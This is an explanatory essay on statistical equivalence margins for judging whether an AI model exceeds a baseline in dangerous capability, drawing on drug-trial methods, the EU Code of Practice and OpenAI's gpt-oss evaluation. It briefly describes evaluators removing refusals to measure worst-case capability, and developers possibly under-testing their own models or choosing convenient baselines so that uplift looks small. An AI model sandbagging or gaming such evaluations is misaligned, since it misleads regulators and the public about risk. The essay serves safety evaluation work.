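# Equivalence margins: how to judge that an AI model is no more capable than a baseline

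## Why finding no significant difference does not show that two models are equal

An equivalence margin is the largest difference between two things that is still too small to matter. The idea comes from drug testing, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheap copy of a medicine works as well as the original. AI developers and regulators face a similar problem before a release, when they may want to say that a new model gives a would-be attacker no more help than an older model or a web search does. The older model or web search is the baseline, and whatever the new model adds to what people can do with the baseline is the uplift.

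To test whether an AI model is no more capable than a baseline, evaluators have models, or people working with them, attempt a set of tasks, then compare the pass rates, meaning the share of attempts that succeed. Two pass rates almost never match exactly, because chance alone can make them differ, so evaluators have to judge whether the gap matters. They usually run a significance test and, if the result is not significant, report "no significant difference" as though the two were equal. That inference is wrong, and it is dangerous in safety work because it can make a more capable model appear no more capable than the baseline.

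### What an ordinary significance test can show

Suppose a baseline model solves 80 of 200 test items (40%) and a new model solves 88 of a separate 200 (44%). Suppose also that everyone agreed beforehand on a margin of 8 percentage points: a gain of 8 or more would matter, a smaller one wouldn't. (Why 8? That depends on the harm a gain could do, and statistics can't supply it.)

The ordinary test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until the data contradict it. Here the null hypothesis is that the two models have the same true pass rate, the rate each would show over an endless supply of similar items. The analyst calculates the probability that chance would produce a gap of at least 4 points, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. This probability is the p-value, here about 0.42. By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value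 is below 0.05. This cut-off is the significance level, the rate of false alarms the analyst accepts when the models are equal. Because 0.42 is well above 0.05, the difference is "not significant".

A confidence interval shows the problem. It is a range of true differences compatible with the data, and the method for calculating a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true difference in 95% of repeated evaluations. For these scores, the interval runs from about −5.7 to +13.7 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes 8 and 12, so the new model could be slightly worse than the old one or a good deal better. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains to biologists that a p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

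A test's power is the probability that it supports a claim when the claim is true. For the ordinary test, the claim is that the models differ, so its power here is the chance of detecting a gain that matters. If the new model's true pass rate were 48%, 8 points above the baseline, 200 items per model would give the test a power of about 37%. In the other 63% of evaluations, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" for a model that had reached the margin. With 20 items per model, the developer could report this roughly nine times in ten.

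An evaluation that is worse at detecting differences is therefore more likely to suggest that a model is no more capable than the baseline. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) reports the same flaw in large projects that repeat published experiments. Some of these projects counted a replication as successful when neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, and anyone can nearly always meet that standard by using small enough samples.

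Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as a sign that the effect was absent, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that an effect existed and the study had missed it. None of the 599 specified the smallest effect of interest, so none had a margin for judging whether an effect was negligible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found that none declared a numerical margin in advance.

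### Reversing the burden of proof

No test can show that two pass rates are exactly equal, because a difference too small to detect always remains possible, but an equivalence test can show that the difference is smaller than a stated amount. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least that large, while an ordinary test starts by assuming no difference. A small or noisy evaluation therefore tends to leave equivalence unproven, whereas in an ordinary test it could produce a nonsignificant result that is mistaken for equivalence.

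The standard equivalence test comes from the approval of generic drugs. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes the usual study, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both the copy and the original, half of them taking the copy first. Researchers measure how much of the active substance reaches the blood, aiming to show that the two products deliver nearly the same amount, which is called "bioequivalence". Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave the field its method in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987). Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) report in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that the rule now requires the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original to fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

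Write D for the true difference, new model minus baseline, and M for the margin. The ordinary test has these hypotheses:

- Null: D = 0.
- Alternative: D is not 0.

The equivalence test has these:

- Null: D is −M or lower, or D is +M or higher.
- Alternative: D lies between −M and +M.

Schuirmann's procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), splits the second null hypothesis into two: "the new model is better by M or more" and "the new model is worse by M or more". The analyst tests each at the 5% level and may declare equivalence, meaning that the difference lies within the margin, only if both tests reject. Failing to reject one or both hypotheses does not prove that the models differ, and Schuirmann notes that a further study could still establish equivalence.

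You can get the same answer by computing the 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between −M and +M. The interval leaves 5% outside at each end, which matches two tests at 5% each. The true difference can't be both above +M and below −M, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence therefore stays at or below 5%, even though the interval is 90% rather than the familiar 95%.

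### Why usually only an increase matters

A generic drug can go wrong in both directions, since too much in the blood is as unwelcome as too little. A claim about dangerous capability is lopsided. If the new model turns out much worse than the old one at helping somebody grow a pathogen, nobody's safety case suffers. All the claim needs is one of Schuirmann's two tests, the one against an increase:

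- Null: D is +M or higher.
- Alternative: D is below +M.

This is a non-superiority test. It uses only the upper end of the 90% interval, which is also the one-sided 95% upper bound. If that bound is below the margin, the claim holds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, calls this a test for inferiority. Names vary a lot between fields, so checking which direction of difference a test rules out is safer than relying on its name.

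The choice between the one-sided and the two-sided test can change the verdict. If a new model solves 30% of 200 items and the baseline solves 40%, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −17.8 to −2.2 percentage points. With a margin of 8 points, the two-sided test (TOST) correctly does not show equivalence, since the new model may be far weaker. The one-sided non-superiority test passes easily. TOST is the right test for someone who plans to replace a model with a cheaper copy, because a loss of capability would matter to them. Someone worried about misuse needs the one-sided test, although a surprising drop may be a reason to check whether the evaluation was working.

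Drug regulators have long used this kind of test in the opposite direction. In a non-inferiority trial, a company compares its new drug with an established one and tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin. "The interest is one-sided", according to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), because a new drug that beats the old one is no problem. For dangerous capabilities, the aim is to show that the new model is not better than the baseline by more than a margin.

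The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) offers a closer parallel. It lists "non-inferior safety" among the aims of a trial, which means showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. An AI developer wants to make almost the same claim, with a successful attack in place of the adverse reaction. The FDA document, however, expressly offers no advice on using such designs for safety.

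Both agencies allow a smaller chance of error than the 5% used above. They use the upper bound of a two-sided 95% interval, and because only the upper side matters, the chance of a false pass is 2.5%. The logic is the same, but the upper bound is slightly higher.

### The same scores with more items

For the two models that scored 40% and 44% on 200 items each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.1 to +12.1 points. The upper bound is above the margin of 8, so we can't conclude that the new model is no more capable, even though the difference was not significant in the ordinary test.

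If each model is instead tested on 4,000 items and the pass rates are the same as before, the ordinary test returns a p-value of about 0.0003. The difference is highly significant, and the new model is better. But the 90% interval has narrowed to between 2.2 and 5.8 points. The claim holds because it allows any difference below 8 points, and the upper bound is within that margin. Under the regulators' stricter reading, the upper bounds would be 13.7 in the earlier example and 6.2 in this one, which would not change either conclusion.

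An ordinary significance test checks whether the difference between two models is zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than the margin. A result on the first settles little about the second. An evaluation that detects a difference can therefore support the claim that a model is no more capable than the baseline by more than the margin, even if another evaluation that detects no difference does not.

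For the second question there are three possible verdicts:

- *Shown to be no more capable.* The upper bound lies below the margin. The phrase is shorthand for "not more capable by as much as the margin", and it leaves room for a small real gain.
- *Shown to exceed the margin.* The whole interval, including its lower end, lies above the margin.
- *Inconclusive.* The margin falls inside the interval, and the evaluation can't settle the matter.

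These five cases use a margin of 8 points, separate items for each model, and the usual normal approximation for the interval.

| Items per model | Baseline | New model | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 44% | −4.1 to +12.1 | No | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 40% | 40.5% | −1.3 to +2.3 | No | Shown to be no more capable |
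| 4,000 | 40% | 44% | +2.2 to +5.8 | Yes | Shown to be no more capable |
| 4,000 | 40% | 49% | +7.2 to +10.8 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 40% | 52% | +10.2 to +13.8 | Yes | Shown to exceed the margin |

A report of "no significant difference" does not distinguish between the first two rows. In the fourth row, the observed gain of 9 points is above the margin, but the true gain could be a little over 7, which is below it. So even 4,000 items do not settle the question when the true gain is close to the margin.

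When the verdict is inconclusive, the developer has not justified the claim it wanted to make. In the first row, nobody has shown that the new model is dangerous, but the developer needed to show that it adds less than 8 points and has not done so.

Reversing the burden of proof also means that a small evaluation is more likely to fail a harmless model than to pass a more capable one. If a new model's true gain is exactly 8 points, the non-superiority test wrongly passes it about 5% of the time regardless of the number of items, compared with 63% or more for the ordinary test. If both models truly solve 40% of items, an evaluation with 200 items each supports the claim only about half the time, which gives the developer a reason to run a larger one. TOST could never succeed at that size, because its 90% interval would be about 16.1 points wide and would have to fit between −8 and +8, a range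 of only 16 points.

For years, drug companies declared two products equivalent if the ordinary test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. This rule would have prevented a claim of equivalence from the 200-item evaluation above, which had 37% power, and from the 4,000-item evaluation, where the difference was small but significant.

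Schuirmann showed that the rule can give odd results, using a margin of 20 units and a study of about a dozen people. If the observed difference is 10 units and its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 6, the products count as equivalent under the rule. If another study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, which makes the estimate three times as precise, the products no longer count as equivalent. TOST gives the opposite, sensible answer in both cases, because the first 90% interval reaches 20.9, just past the margin, while the second stops at 13.6, well within it.

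The old rule had no fixed error rate either. Schuirmann calculated the chance that it would pass two products as equivalent when their true difference equaled the margin. This chance was at most 6.0% in a study of that size and 9.6% in a larger one, and the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

### A real case of differences that are detectable and negligible

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, built a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight of the fifteen puzzle types, the Korean version is a direct translation with the same generator and settings, and they asked whether models do equally well in both languages. This compares two versions of a test with the model held fixed, but the statistics are the same as for comparing two models. The two-sided test is the right one because a handicap in either language would matter.

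The margin was set in advance at ±10 points, based on how the puzzles had been tuned. A reference model was meant to solve about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium and 25% of the hard, each give or take 10 points. A difference between languages of less than 10 points is therefore smaller than the tolerance the benchmark allows within its own difficulty levels.

Choi and colleagues analysed the twelve models that scored well enough overall, each on 2,400 items per language. The gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and TOST supported equivalence for all twelve. For three of the puzzle types, the English and Korean items came from identical random seeds, which gave 900 matched pairs per model. Choi and colleagues ran both a standard difference test and a paired equivalence test on these pairs. The difference test was McNemar's, which uses only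 the pairs where a model solves one version and fails the other. It found a significant difference for four models, with gaps of 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points. The equivalence test supported equivalence for all twelve models, including those four.

The four significant McNemar results deserve some suspicion. Choi and colleagues adjusted their equivalence tests for running twelve at once but did not adjust the McNemar tests, and none of the four results would stay significant with the same adjustment. The full set of items gives stronger evidence of a difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of the English puzzles and 44.5% of the Korean ones, and with 2,400 items in each language, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 90% interval calculated from those figures runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points. The model therefore does seem to be somewhat better in English, and the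 gap is within the margin of 10 points. It would also be within a margin of 8, but if Choi and colleagues had chosen 5, the same data could not have supported equivalence for this model.

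## Choosing the baseline and wording the claim

A margin of 8 percentage points has no meaning until the evaluator names the baseline. Suppose that 40% of people who use a new model complete a difficult laboratory planning task, compared with 38% of those who use the best model that anyone can download, 35% of those who use the developer's previous model and 20% of those who have only the internet. The new model's uplift is then 2, 5 or 20 points, depending on the baseline. Ignoring sampling error, it is within the margin for the first two baselines and far outside it for the third. A developer who sees these figures before choosing the baseline can choose one that gives the conclusion they want.

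### What a claim has to specify

The claim "our new model is no more dangerous than the last one" is too vague to test. The evaluator first has to settle the margin, the baseline, which version of each model to compare, which capability to measure, and whether the claim is about an average or every test.

The choice of version matters because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) evaluated gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download, run and alter. On one set of questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. The rival models also refused, but the researchers bypassed those refusals. Comparing only the release version with these rivals would have made gpt-oss look harmless beside them. The researchers also tested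 a version of gpt-oss that does not refuse, since people who download the model can train its refusals away.

A claim about the safeguarded version of a model can make sense if people can reach the model only through the developer's own service. Such a claim is partly about the safeguards, so it no longer holds if someone finds a way around them.

The claim should name a capability narrower than "biology", because a model can improve at one biology task and not at others. Wallace and colleagues used separate tests for finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, explaining failed experiments, recalling the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, and planning an attack.

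The margin can apply to the average gain across tests or to the gain on every test. Suppose a new model's gains over the baseline on five tests are +12, +1, −1, −3 and −4 points. The average gain is 1 point, well within a margin of 8, but the 12-point gain on one test exceeds that margin. If that test covers the step where most would-be attackers fail, the average hides the only change that matters. If all five tests measure the same skill, the 12 may be mostly luck, and the average is the better guide. A claim about every test is stricter, and checking many tests at once creates additional statistical problems.

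A testable claim might read, "With refusals removed and web browsing switched on for both versions, version 2's average solve rate on these protocol problems is less than 8 percentage points higher than version 1's." The wording is clumsy, but a reader can tell what result would prove it wrong.

### Three baselines and what each can show

| Baseline | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
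| People with the internet only | The model adds little to what people can do without it | Whether "the internet" includes the AI models people can find there |
| The developer's earlier model | The new release changes little | Whether the earlier model was safe |
| Open-weight models already available | Publishing the model adds little to what anyone can download | Whether the models anyone can download are already dangerous |

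The internet-only baseline, which evaluators use for control groups in trials with human participants, supports the strongest conclusion. If people with the model do hardly better than people with only a search engine, the model gives that kind of person little help with that task. This baseline is also the hardest for a capable model to pass, because the uplift includes everything AI has added, including advances by other developers.

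A developer's own earlier model is the most convenient baseline because the developer can run both models on the same items, with the same tools and the same safeguards removed. But passing the comparison is a reason to think the new model is safe only if a careful assessment found the earlier one safe. If nobody assessed the earlier model, passing shows only that the new model is no more capable.

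Open-weight models support a different argument, that an attacker gains little from the new model because a comparable one is already free. Since no one can recall downloaded weights, this baseline is unlikely to fall. But its measured level depends on how hard the evaluator worked to get good results from the open-weight model. A developer that tests a rival's model carelessly will measure too low a baseline and overstate its own model's uplift. The developer may also be tempted to put too little effort into testing its own model, because poor results would make the uplift look small.

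### The European Union's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the fullest published rule for such comparisons. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code came out on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

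Appendix 2 of that chapter lets a signatory do less for a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model". To serve as the reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment. In the second case, the assessment must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, must have received a report on it.
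- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A rival's open-weight model does not automatically qualify as a baseline, because a company can download the weights and still lack other information needed for a full assessment.

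A highly capable model can be a safe reference if its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The drafters' introduction to the chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among the most advanced models then on the EU market, so it meets the date condition. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic had decided as a precaution that this model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and had added protections to match. A new model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards would not be similarly safe.

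The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in the risk.
- No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

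The signatory must also allow for uncertainty, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", when judging the scores and the known differences, so good benchmark scores are necessary but not sufficient. The word "all" means the claim covers every test, so a model with the five gains listed earlier could not qualify on its average. Samwald and colleagues also specify that "model" means a single version in the chapter's comparisons, so a result for one version does not cover another with different tools or safeguards.

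A model that qualifies escapes several duties:

| Duty | What changes |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Falls away for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Falls away for that risk |
| A new report to the AI Office at least every six months (most capable models only) | Falls away if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| A public summary of the report on the model | Falls away |
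| A public summary of the company's safety framework | Falls away only if all the company's models qualify |

Most of these exemptions reduce outside scrutiny. The company still has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and justify its use of Appendix 2 to the AI Office. But if it is wrong about the similarity, fewer outsiders could notice, so the size of the permitted increase matters more. METR's template would also let a company run lighter evaluations of the model, an exemption the Code does not list.

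A reference model can later lose its status, for instance if an incident gives reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference for the new model or complete everything it skipped. The new model can stay on the market during that time, even though the original reason for its lighter treatment no longer holds.

No company appears to have said publicly that it has relied on Appendix 2. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because companies send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. The best illustration is a hypothetical example from *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and imagines a developer training three models at once, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. After showing that Opus is safe,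 the developer could use it as the reference for the other two if they have similar safeguards. The rule makes most sense in a case like this, because the smaller models will probably score so far below the reference that the exact margin will hardly matter.

### Measurement error and tolerable increase are different quantities

The margin matters when the new model scores slightly higher than the baseline, but the Code gives no number for it. The Code also doesn't specify the size of a "negligible" error, a "minor" increase or a "sufficiently wide" safety margin. METR's template gives no numbers either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years. As of October 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have put a figure on any of these terms.

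The terms lack numbers, and they also describe different things. Measurement error shrinks as the evaluator adds test items, but the equivalence margin, which is the tolerable increase, stays the same.

The claim has to allow for some error. Even if two models were identical, the new one would score higher on at least one of five independent benchmarks about 97% of the time. But a company might take "within a negligible margin of error" to mean that any excess small enough to be chance is acceptable. That would amount to an ordinary significance test, and the smallest evaluations would allow the largest excess.

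The table compares that reading with a non-superiority test with a 3-point margin. The two models attempt separate sets of items, and the calculation uses the standard error for true pass rates of about 40%.

| Items per model | Largest observed gain that passes if chance could explain it | Largest observed gain that passes if the upper bound must be below 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +16.1 | −13.1 |
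| 200 | +8.1 | −5.1 |
| 1,000 | +3.6 | −0.6 |
| 4,000 | +1.8 | +1.2 |

With 50 items, a company using the lenient reading could accept a model that scored 16 points above the reference. Under the non-superiority test, the same evaluation could support the claim only if the new model scored at least 13 points below the reference.

The instruction about the safety margin favours the stricter reading, because Samwald and colleagues list measurement error among the uncertainties that the margin has to cover. More error should therefore make it harder for a model to qualify. An upper bound does this automatically, because it adds the error to the observed gain. The safety margin can also cover other doubts. For example, if evaluators suspect that the new model could score 1 point higher than it did in their tests, they could require the upper bound to be below 2 points instead of 3.

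A sensible way to apply Appendix 2 would therefore be to first choose the tolerable increase based on the risk, then subtract an allowance for doubts the statistics don't capture, and require the upper bound to fall below the remainder. The Code does not spell out this procedure. It lists large enough samples, statistical significance and power among the signs of a rigorous evaluation, but a company could report all three without stating a margin.

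A separate clause in the chapter allows no increase. It exempts a model from the Code's security duties, which are meant to prevent theft of the weights, if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing. As a statistical claim, "inferior" requires the upper bound on the difference in scores (new model minus open-weight model) to be below zero. If the open-weight model solved 80 of 200 items, the new one would have to solve 64 or fewer of a separate 200.

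### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues carried out the best-documented comparison with open-weight models, to find out whether the release would advance the frontier of biological and cyber capabilities. They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight baselines (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a model available only through OpenAI. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

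The main comparison used a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as capable as possible in the dangerous areas. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge and lower on the other three of OpenAI's main biology tests. It also scored lower than o3 on the cybersecurity tests. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, so that test could not have revealed a difference between them.

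The results against the open-weight models were less uniform:

| Biology test | The specially trained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Practical know-how | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than the competing models |
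| Average of four outside tests | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, though the ordinary gpt-oss was significantly better at troubleshooting. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the outside tests, which did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

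Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not set a numerical margin for "significantly", so readers can't check the conclusion against a standard. If the estimates were exact, a gain of 3 to 5 points would be within a margin of 8 but would reach or exceed a margin of 3. But some of the confidence intervals were several points wide, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable.

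The verdict also depends on whether the claim is about the average or about every test. The results fit the claim that something similar already exists on most tests, but not the claim that gpt-oss is better on none, because it did better on troubleshooting. If an open-weight rival had been the reference under Appendix 2, OpenAI would have had to argue that this gain was minor and did not materially raise the risk.

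Wallace and colleagues gave special training to OpenAI's gpt-oss but not to the rival models. This underestimates what attackers could already do with the rivals, so it probably exaggerates the uplift from gpt-oss. When gpt-oss only matched a rival, the case that it added little is therefore stronger than it looks from the scores. When gpt-oss came out ahead, part of its lead may come from the unequal training, although that can't explain why the version without special training led in troubleshooting.

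### How small increases add up

If a developer compares each release only with the one before it, small permitted increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each release may score up to 3 percentage points higher than the last. If the original model solves 40% of items, the next five releases may solve 43%, 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%. Each passes its comparison, but the fifth scores 15 points higher than the original, five times the increase allowed for a single release.

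A properly run test slows this drift, because a release whose true gain is exactly 3 points has only a 5% chance of passing. Smaller gains pass easily if the test is large. The next table shows a release's chance of passing against the previous release and against the original model. It assumes a true gain of 1.5 points per release and a non-superiority test with a margin of 3 points, using 20,000 new items per model for each comparison.

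| Release | True pass rate | Chance of passing against the previous release | Chance of passing against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 92% | 5% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 92% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 91% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 91% | Under 0.01% |

If each release is compared with the previous one, there is about a 65% chance that all five pass, even though the last is 7.5 points better than the original. If each is compared with the original instead, the second release will almost certainly fail. The developer then has to assess that release directly rather than rely on its similarity to the original.

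A fixed reference works only if the developer can't replace it whenever a model fails. Appendix 2 seems to offer some protection. A model released since July 2025 can become a safe reference only after a full risk assessment, and the Code treats a similarly safe model as not having completed one. On the most natural reading, such a model can't be the reference for the next one, though Samwald and colleagues do not say so outright. A company could still do the full assessment for every release and move the reference each time. It would then have to check each model against limits on the risk itself, so it would at least examine the rise.

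Better tools can also raise the original model's score. Suppose that model solved 40% of items in 2025 but solves 47% with 2026 software, and the new model solves 49% with the same software. The new model adds 2 points to what the original model can do now, but its score is 9 points above the 2025 result. Evaluators should rerun the original model with current tools to judge what the new model contributes, but they need the 2025 score to judge how far capability has risen since the reference date. When they make a claim about a fixed reference, they have to specify which comparison they mean.

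### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. The argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one does little to stop the attack and deprives legitimate users. Wallace and colleagues gave this reasoning more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little to intervene once the weights are public.

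The argument holds only if the existing model is a real substitute for the new one. Equal test scores do not guarantee that. Wallace and colleagues note that their evaluations did not capture differences in how easy models are to run, how easy they are to train further, and how often they make up answers. A model that matches its rivals on every benchmark but runs on much cheaper hardware could give many more people the same capability.

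A deeper objection is that the baseline rises with each release. If five developers in turn each publish an open-weight model 3 points better than the best one available, each can truthfully say that it added only 3 points, yet together they have added 15. A developer can't prevent this by keeping its own earlier model as the fixed reference, because other developers' releases also raise the baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

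A defender of marginal risk can correctly reply that the fifth developer did not cause the first 12 points and could not undo them by holding back. But every developer in the series can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody is answerable for the total. An absolute limit deals with this better than a smaller margin, which would only delay the same result. If the starting point is 40% and no developer may release a model that solves more than 50%, the releases at 43%, 46% and 49% can go ahead, but the one at 52% can't, however little it improves on the previous model.

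A shared reference with a fixed date, such as the best open-weight model on 1 January 2026, would also reveal the rise. But it changes the claim, because a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers have today could still exceed the fixed reference by more than the margin if other developers have released stronger models since that date. Both figures are worth reporting, since the comparison with today's baseline describes the effect of this release and the comparison with the fixed reference describes how far the whole field has advanced.

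Some companies' safety policies include clauses that extend marginal reasoning to cases where a competitor deploys a system that may be unsafe. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told the Code's signatories in July 2026 that companies should use these "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the AI Office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These clauses warrant caution because they lack the main protection in Appendix 2, which requires the reference model to have acceptable risks. If the baseline is a competitor's unsafe system, a new model can be no more dangerous than the baseline and still be unsafe.

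## Deriving the margin from the harm to be avoided

The examples so far have assumed margins of 3 or 8 percentage points without justifying either. To defend a margin, a developer has to explain why a gain just below it would be tolerable. The best way to do this is to start from the harm and work back to a test score, but that requires facts that evaluators often lack. Without those facts, they can set the margin at a fraction of the distance from the baseline's score to a dangerous one, compare the margin with known gaps between groups, or ask experts.

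### From tolerable harm to a test score

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from misuse with a simple formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success kills 10 people. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If a regulator allows a new model to add at most one expected death a year, the total may rise by a factor of at most 1.1. If the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm per success, the chance of success may rise by the same factor, from 1% to 1.1%.

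Evaluators can't measure that chance directly, so they use a proxy, a test whose score should rise and fall with it. Suppose each 10-point gain on the proxy multiplies the chance of success by 1.3. A gain of d points then multiplies it by 1.3^(d/10), and the margin M is the gain at which this factor reaches 1.1:

1.3^(M/10) = 1.1, so M = 10 × ln(1.1) / ln(1.3) ≈ 3.6 points

If the upper bound on the new model's gain is below 3.6 points, the extra harm should stay within the regulator's limit. The calculation assumes that equal gains in score multiply success by equal factors. If success rose in a straight line instead, the margin would be 3.3 points, so the shape of the relationship makes little difference here. Its steepness, or slope, makes a great deal:

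| A 10-point gain multiplies the chance of success by | Margin for a tolerated factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 points |
| 1.2 | 5.2 points |
| 1.3 | 3.6 points |
| 1.5 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |

If the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2, the margin could be anywhere from 10 points down to 1.4. The cautious choice is 1.4, because the claim then holds for every multiplier in the range. However, confirming a margin of 1.4 points takes about fifty times as many test items as confirming one of 10.

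A model can also lead more people to attempt the harm. If attempts rise by 5%, the chance of success can rise by only about 4.8% before total harm reaches the limit, and the margin falls from 3.6 points to 1.8. If attempts rise by 10%, the margin is zero. A model that is merely cheaper or easier to use could have this effect, which no capability test would detect.

The margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a service open to any paying customer, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. If restricted access halved the added harm, the margin in the example would grow from 3.6 points to 6.9. If open weights doubled it, the margin would shrink to 1.9. Both factors are invented for the example, and Anterola and colleagues have no measured ones either.

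### How much extra harm is tolerable?

Even a tolerated factor of 1.1 can permit a lot of harm if the baseline is high. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, so a 10% increase would add about $50 billion a year.

Anterola and colleagues compare the harm that AI adds with a figure of $1 billion, taken from California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require companies to guard against catastrophic risks, defined as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the Californian figure refers to a single incident, while their figure for added harm is a yearly total, so they treat the $1 billion as a rough yardstick. The laws also don't define harm below $1 billion as acceptable.

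If the tolerated increase were $1 billion a year, harm could rise by a factor of only 1.002. If harm multiplies by 1.3 for every 10 points, the margin would be less than a tenth of a point, which no realistic evaluation could confirm. The baseline estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but even at the low end the margin would be only about 0.4 points.

So two people who both say they tolerate "a small increase" could end up with margins that differ by a factor of almost fifty. It is safer to state the tolerance as an amount of harm and then convert it into a factor, because readers can judge $50 billion more easily than a factor of 1.1.

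### The unknown slope

Computer attacks offer the best chance of estimating the slope, because evaluators can build a simulated network and let models attack it. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
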